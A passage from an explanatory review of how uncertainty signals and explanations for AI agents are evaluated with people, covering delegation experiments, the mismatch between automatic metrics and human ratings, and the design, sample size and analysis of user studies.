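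One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the truck's stated confidence would be 80% on all routes that seem safe to her, and 30% or 40% on those that seem risky. The developer would need a record of her impressions as well as the outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez also analysed data from tasks in which people had received advice from a classifier, and the results suggest that better alignment may lead to better decisions.

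Some experiments now record the user's own confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants report how confident they are in their own ability and choose whether to delegate grammar, travel and image-question tasks to an AI system. The analysis uses their confidence on one trial to predict whether they delegate on the next. A rational user should delegate less when she is more confident in herself. The study also measures participants' beliefs about the AI system, so researchers can test whether self-confidence affects delegation separately from those beliefs. An experimenter could add the AI system's stated confidence to such a design and test directly whether it is aligned with the user's.

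### What differed between the experiments

| Experiment | What people saw | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery truck (Israelsen and Ahmed) | Ratings of the outlook and of the planning | Send or hold the truck | Higher scores, slightly more trust |
| Grid robot (Conlon and colleagues) | A label for the chance of reaching the goal | Drive, let the robot drive or give up | Fewer failures, more abandoned tasks |
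| Tetris (Li and colleagues) | Distance from situations with earlier feedback | Train the agent | More feedback, no demonstrated gain in performance |
| Income (Zhang and colleagues) | The model's confidence in each case | Accept or reject its answer | Better-placed reliance, no gain in accuracy |
| Frogger (Sequeira and Gervasio) | Clips chosen by uncertainty and other measures | Rate three players | Accuracy varied with the agent and the question |

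Reports helped most in the two robot experiments. In both, the report forecast the outcome of the task ahead, which a person needs to know to decide whether to delegate it. The forecast came from simulations or planning in an artificial world that the robot could model well. It also gave participants new information, because they could not easily work it out from the map.

The Tetris chart showed closeness to earlier feedback, which doesn't indicate whether the agent plays well. In the income task, the confidence values were informative, but the participants knew too little themselves to correct the model's mistakes. The Frogger viewers had to infer general ability from a few seconds of unusual play.

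These explanations are tentative because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success. Only the grid-robot study deliberately varied the quality of the report, and its participants followed good and bad reports alike. The reports in both robot studies were probably more accurate than the signals current agents give outside a simulator. If people were as willing to follow a coding agent that states 73% confidence but succeeds 35% of the time, they would delegate most of the tasks that fail.

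## Why user studies come next, and how they are designed

Researchers who only compute scores must assume that a signal or explanation with a better score will also help people more. When researchers have tested this assumption, it has often been wrong.

### Automatic scores and people's ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) scored counterfactual explanations by computer and asked people to rate the same ones. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's output. For example, a model that classified a mushroom as poisonous might have classified it as edible if the mushroom had not smelled of fish.

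The researchers selected 85 explanations: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. Each of 167 online participants rated 12 of them by answering five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable and whether it was satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into one quality score per explanation and also computed seven common metrics, including the number of features changed, the size of the change and how closely the changed case resembled the training data.

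Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the quality score. The trust score measures how much closer the changed case is to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also differed between topics. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with people's ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, several correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52, and for heart disease none correlated significantly. The researchers conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing this scale.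 If they didn't, both preferences were the opposite of what they describe, though the correlations would be just as weak either way.

Several weak metrics can sometimes predict well together, so the researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven with five kinds of prediction model. They measured R² on explanations not used to fit the model. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that. The best kind of model, a random forest, had an average R² of −0.47. In the example they show in detail, which predicts satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and had an R² of 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

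These results are evidence against using the metrics in place of people's ratings, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship. Within each subject, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or more. With 30 explanations, a measured correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.44. A model with seven inputs can also easily fit noise when there are so few examples.

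An earlier study of question-answering systems had a similar result. The systems answer a question and select the sentences that support the answer, and a public leaderboard scores both against human annotations. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) asked 75 crowd workers to judge ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most rank correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5. The scores for correct answers matched people's ratings of correctness, but no explanation score closely matched any single rating of the explanations.

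The leaderboard's main score also seemed to become less informative over time. Its correlation with people's ratings fell from moderate to weak or even negative as developers submitted newer systems. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. Ten real systems over several years are weak evidence of a trend, but uncertainty signals carry the same risk. A designer who wanted high Confidence scores could get them by lowering the entropy weight in training, without making the agent more competent.

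Both studies compared automatic scores with people's opinions. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured how well people performed with saliency maps, the image highlighting tested in the randomisation checks. The maps sometimes improved performance, but often made no difference or made it worse. Automatic metrics typically failed to match these results either.

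### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts also mentioned some form of testing with people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had evaluated their method with people.

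The true share is probably higher, because the second search could miss user studies and Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that failed it. To pass, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Neither "user study" nor "participants" qualified. Liedeker and colleagues' paper had 167 participants, but its abstract has no qualifying phrase, so this method would count it as a paper without human evaluation.

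The total also includes papers that make no claim about users, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority. They argue that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, the share of papers that tested their methods on people would rise only from 0.7% to 7%. Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning report a higher share. Saulières found user studies in 23% of papers, and Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a count of 16 in 74, or 22%.

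Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and some involved only two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked people whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

Paying participants is a minor obstacle for a short online study. Liedeker and colleagues paid £2.75 per person, or about £460 for the 167 people in their analysis. Finding pilots, doctors or security analysts who did not help build the system is harder. Ethics review adds another step, which Towers and colleagues completed before their survey. Neither team measured how often ethics review delays or prevents a study.

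The evidence on publication incentives is indirect. Suh and colleagues found 109 papers that used the language of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts but included no test of the method on people. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Suh and colleagues urge reviewers to object to such claims, which suggests that researchers can often publish without a user study.

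### A computed advantage and a user test in one paper

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, compared two explanation methods in computer experiments and then tested both on people. The explanations show a situation in which a reinforcement-learning agent would have chosen a different action. Earlier methods look for a situation with similar features to the current one, but two situations that look alike can be many moves apart. RACCER instead searches through sequences of moves, favouring situations that are a few moves away, that the agent is likely to reach, and in which it would reliably choose the other action.

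The user test took place in a small grid game, in which the agent has to shoot a dragon and may need to cut through trees or walls first. The table compares RACCER with an older method, GANterfactual-RL:

| Measure | RACCER | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an explanation | 75.4% | 100% |
| Agent really chooses the other action | 100% | 58% |
| Distance in moves, scaled from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.98 |
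| Risk that the moves don't lead to the other action (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| People predict the agent's action correctly | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| People choose the right agent for a stated preference | 53.2% | 58.6% |

RACCER's computed advantage is large, partly because of how the researchers measured it. RACCER optimises the distance and the risk directly. When a search could not reach the older method's situation, that method received the worst possible score of 1.

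In the user test, 121 people passed the attention checks. They studied ten situations with explanations for each of two agents, then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations. The group that saw RACCER's explanations got about 5 percentage points more predictions right, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0185 in a one-tailed test). Participants also chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The two groups did not differ significantly on these choices, and both were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

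RACCER's advantage therefore only partly carried over. People rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable, even though RACCER was designed partly to give actionable advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either method was better than giving no explanation.

### A follow-up study for an uncertainty display

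In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call a measure objective if it records what people do, as the prediction test in RACCER does. Their other examples include identifying an agent's goal, working out what change in the situation would alter its action, and completing a task with it. They argue that the measure should fit the purpose of the explanation. An uncertainty display is meant to help someone judge whether an agent will succeed, so participants should predict success and decide whether to delegate.

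The researcher first runs the agent on several hundred tasks and records the signal and the outcome of each. Participants then see 40 of these tasks, which are new to them, without learning the results. For each task, they estimate the chance of success and choose whether to delegate, and their bonus depends on the recorded outcome. The researcher assigns participants at random to four groups:

| Group | What participants see with each task | What a comparison with the real signal isolates |
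|---|---|---|
| Real signal | The agent's signal for that task | – |
| No signal | Only the task | The total effect of adding the display |
| Shuffled signal | A signal taken at random from another task | The effect of matching each signal to its own task |
| Past record | The agent's success rate on earlier tasks of that type | The advantage over a simple alternative |

The shuffled signal looks the same as the real one and has the same mix of high and low values, but carries no information about the task. Comparing it with no signal isolates the effect of merely seeing a display, which the grid-robot study's outcome test could not do.

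The study also needs a no-signal group, because a shuffled signal can do harm. In the earlier delegation example, an ideal user of the real signal earns 0.267 per task, and someone who always delegates earns 0.20. A person who trusts the shuffled signal delegates two thirds of the tasks, but these succeed only at the overall rate of 60%, so she earns ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.133. The real signal beats the shuffled one by 0.133, but half of that gap is harm caused by the shuffled signal. Partly for such reasons, a researcher might hesitate to use a shuffled signal at all. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Using recorded tasks avoids real damage, and the researcher can explain the deception afterwards.

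If the researcher shuffles the signal across all tasks, participants who see the real signal may do better only because it shows which type of task is hard. If she shuffles within each type, the shuffled signal keeps that information, so any remaining advantage of the real signal must come from differences between individual tasks. A fifth group that sees both the past record and the real signal would show what the signal adds for someone who already has the record.

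#### Successes, failures and appropriate reliance

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, a participant can be right 90% of the time by always predicting success. The researcher can prevent this by choosing 20 successes and 20 failures for each participant. But changing the mix also changes the success rate for each signal level. In the delegation example, 70% of "high" tasks and 40% of "low" tasks succeed. In a balanced set, these figures fall to about 61% and 31%. The researcher would have to recalculate any percentages on the screen, including those in the past record, for the balanced set.

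Appropriate reliance means delegating the tasks that will succeed and refusing those that will fail, so the researcher should measure the two rates separately. Suppose participants delegate 80% of successes and refuse 20% of failures without the signal display, and delegate 60% of successes and refuse 40% of failures with it. The average of the two rates is 50% in both cases, so they have become more cautious but no better at telling the tasks apart. An ideal user of the delegation signal would delegate 78% of successes and refuse 50% of failures, for an average of 64%.

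The average of the two rates gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If a failed task is much worse than a missed opportunity, the researcher should also calculate what participants would earn under realistic payoffs and the agent's usual mix of tasks.

How long participants take to decide also matters, because an operator may have only seconds. Gyevnar and Towers recommend recording this time but warn that it is very noisy. A long pause may mean that the display is confusing, or that the participant is thinking carefully or was interrupted. Setting a time limit for all groups would show whether the display still helps under pressure.

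#### How many people to recruit

Suppose participants with no signal average 55% on the combined measure of reliance, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 60%. This is below the 64% that an ideal user would get from the signal alone. With 40 decisions each, chance alone gives the participants' scores a standard deviation of about 8 points. If real differences in skill add another 6, the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

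n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

For a single comparison at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The result is 2 × 2.80² × (10 / 5)², or 63 people per group.

The researcher wants to compare the real signal with three alternatives, which gives her three chances of a false positive. If she divides the 5% among the three comparisons, z₁ rises to 2.39 and each group needs 84 people, for a total of 336. Gajcin and Dusparic excluded 21% of their participants for failing attention checks, so she should recruit about 425 people to allow for the same loss. At £5 each, the rate that Towers and colleagues paid, this would cost about £2,100 before platform fees.

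Detecting half the difference would take four times as many people. Asking each person to do more tasks helps less, because it doesn't reduce differences in skill between people. With 80 tasks each, the standard deviation would still be about 8 points. The calculation also counts each participant once, which avoids the grid-robot study's mistake of treating every task as independent.

#### Fixing the analysis in advance

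Before collecting data, the researcher should publish the main outcome, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. Otherwise she could try several analyses and report the most favourable one. Towers and colleagues tested whether correct and incorrect answers took different amounts of time. They ran a separate test for each of four kinds of explanation, and one was significant (p = 0.029). If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one of the four being significant at the 0.05 level would be 19%.

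She should also state in advance the smallest improvement that would matter. With 84 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between groups extends about 3 points on either side of the estimate. If the groups scored the same, she could rule out an improvement of 5 points but not one of 2.

### When ratings and performance disagree

A badly chosen task or question can make even a large user study misleading. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned about two common shortcuts. One is a proxy task, in which participants predict what an AI system will do instead of using it to make a decision, and the other is asking participants for their opinions. According to Schuff and colleagues' summary of the results, participants trusted one decision-support system more and rated it as more helpful,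 but performed significantly better with the other. In a study of an uncertainty display, predicting whether the agent will succeed is a simplified version of deciding whether to delegate to it, so the delegation decision should be the main outcome.

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people's satisfaction distinguishes useful explanations from empty ones. Their 189 participants had to choose the best ages for fictional people to claim a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw an explanation with useful information, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group saw a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds nothing, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The third group saw only the correct answer. All three groups then did ten new cases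 without help:

| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |

People who saw useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who saw placebic ones (p = 0.0025). The group with useful explanations differed significantly from the group without explanations in the bonuses they earned (p = 0.036), but not in their errors (p = 0.07). Yet the two groups that saw explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent (within half a point on a seven-point scale).

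Two of the three satisfaction statements were about how much people enjoyed the agent or working with it, so equal scores may partly mean that both versions were equally pleasant. People who rated themselves better prepared by the practice made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. They were therefore a better guide to how well a person had done than to which explanation was better.

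Towers and colleagues found a similar mismatch with explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred participants saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to choose its goal from the four. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, and guessing would give 25%:

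| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals with the sentence. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with them was the second-highest. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have wrongly ranked the sentence above the expected rewards.

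Accuracy scores can also mislead. Most of the advantage of the expected rewards came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants could recognise from a minus sign because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the sentence, 46.5% of answers were right when the agent's goal was to survive, but participants also chose "survive" more often than any other goal, whatever the agent was doing. If the researchers had tested only the agent that tried to survive, the sentence would have looked much more informative than it was.

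Gyevnar and Towers still recommend asking for ratings. People may refuse to use a display they dislike, even if it would help them. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also reveal a danger that measuring accuracy alone would miss. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people shown the sentence were right less often when they were very confident than when they were unsure. If an uncertainty display had this effect, operators would be least likely to check the decisions that most needed checking.

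### Small samples, crowd workers and single interfaces

A small sample of participants can hide a useful effect or exaggerate a chance one. Schuff and colleagues had only five people for each system, so one generous worker could noticeably raise a system's average. The result may also depend on a few odd tasks if all participants see the same 40, even with hundreds of participants. Schuff and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing each worker's 25 questions from a pool of 100.

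Most participants in these experiments were online workers, not operators. They had only the information on the screen, whereas an experienced dispatcher may also know about a hazard that the truck has not detected. Online workers also lose only a few pence after a bad decision, while a dispatcher may lose a vehicle. These differences could make a display look more or less useful than it would be at work. A researcher could use online workers to find faults in the design, then test the final version on a smaller group of dispatchers.

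Short sessions add to the difference. Participants in Towers and colleagues' survey took a median of 14 minutes to learn about four kinds of explanation and answer 16 questions, and several said they were confused. An operator who used one display every day would have time to learn what its values mean.

Each result also depends on how the interface presents the signal. The same forecast can appear as "70%", as "good" or as a coloured bar, and people may respond differently to each. If participants do no better with a coloured bar than without it, the signal may be useless or the bar may be hard to read. Testing two presentations of the same signal would help separate these explanations.

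The task can change the result. In Müller's review, saliency maps usually helped people judge the AI system only when it was wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only when the system was right. The effects also depended strongly on what the researchers compared the maps with. One successful experiment therefore shows that a display helped certain people with a certain task, compared with a certain alternative.

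### Developers as users

SRI's toolkit is meant for experts in reinforcement learning, which is a good reason to study participants other than online workers. But the toolkit still needs user studies, because developers who debug an agent are users too. They can overlook a pattern or misread a plot, and Suh and colleagues note that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to design.

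Debugging is also easy to test, because a researcher can create a fault and check whether people find it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 70 people who were not AI experts. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agents failed. Participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For each snapshot, one group also saw a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action.

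Participants had to identify the fault by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. With the extra pictures, 65% of answers were correct, compared with 27% without them. Both groups took about the same time. The advantage appeared in all four scenarios, although in the hardest one only 27% of people with the pictures found the fault, compared with 3% of those without.

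A researcher could test SRI's replay tool on developers in the same way. She would prepare a set of StarCraft II agents with known faults, for example by leaving SiegeTanks out of one agent's training or reversing the sign of a reward for another. She would also include some agents without an inserted fault, to see how often developers report problems that aren't there. Each developer would examine half the agents with replays alone and the other half with replays and plots of the interestingness measures. She would mainly measure the share of faults found, the number of false reports and the time taken. Because each developer works both with and without the plots, differences in skill largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer experts than one with separate groups.

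A developer can check some conclusions without a user study, for example by giving an agent more training with SiegeTanks and measuring whether it succeeds more often. A researcher would still have to compare developers' work with and without the plots to find out whether the plots helped the developer notice that the agent needed that training.
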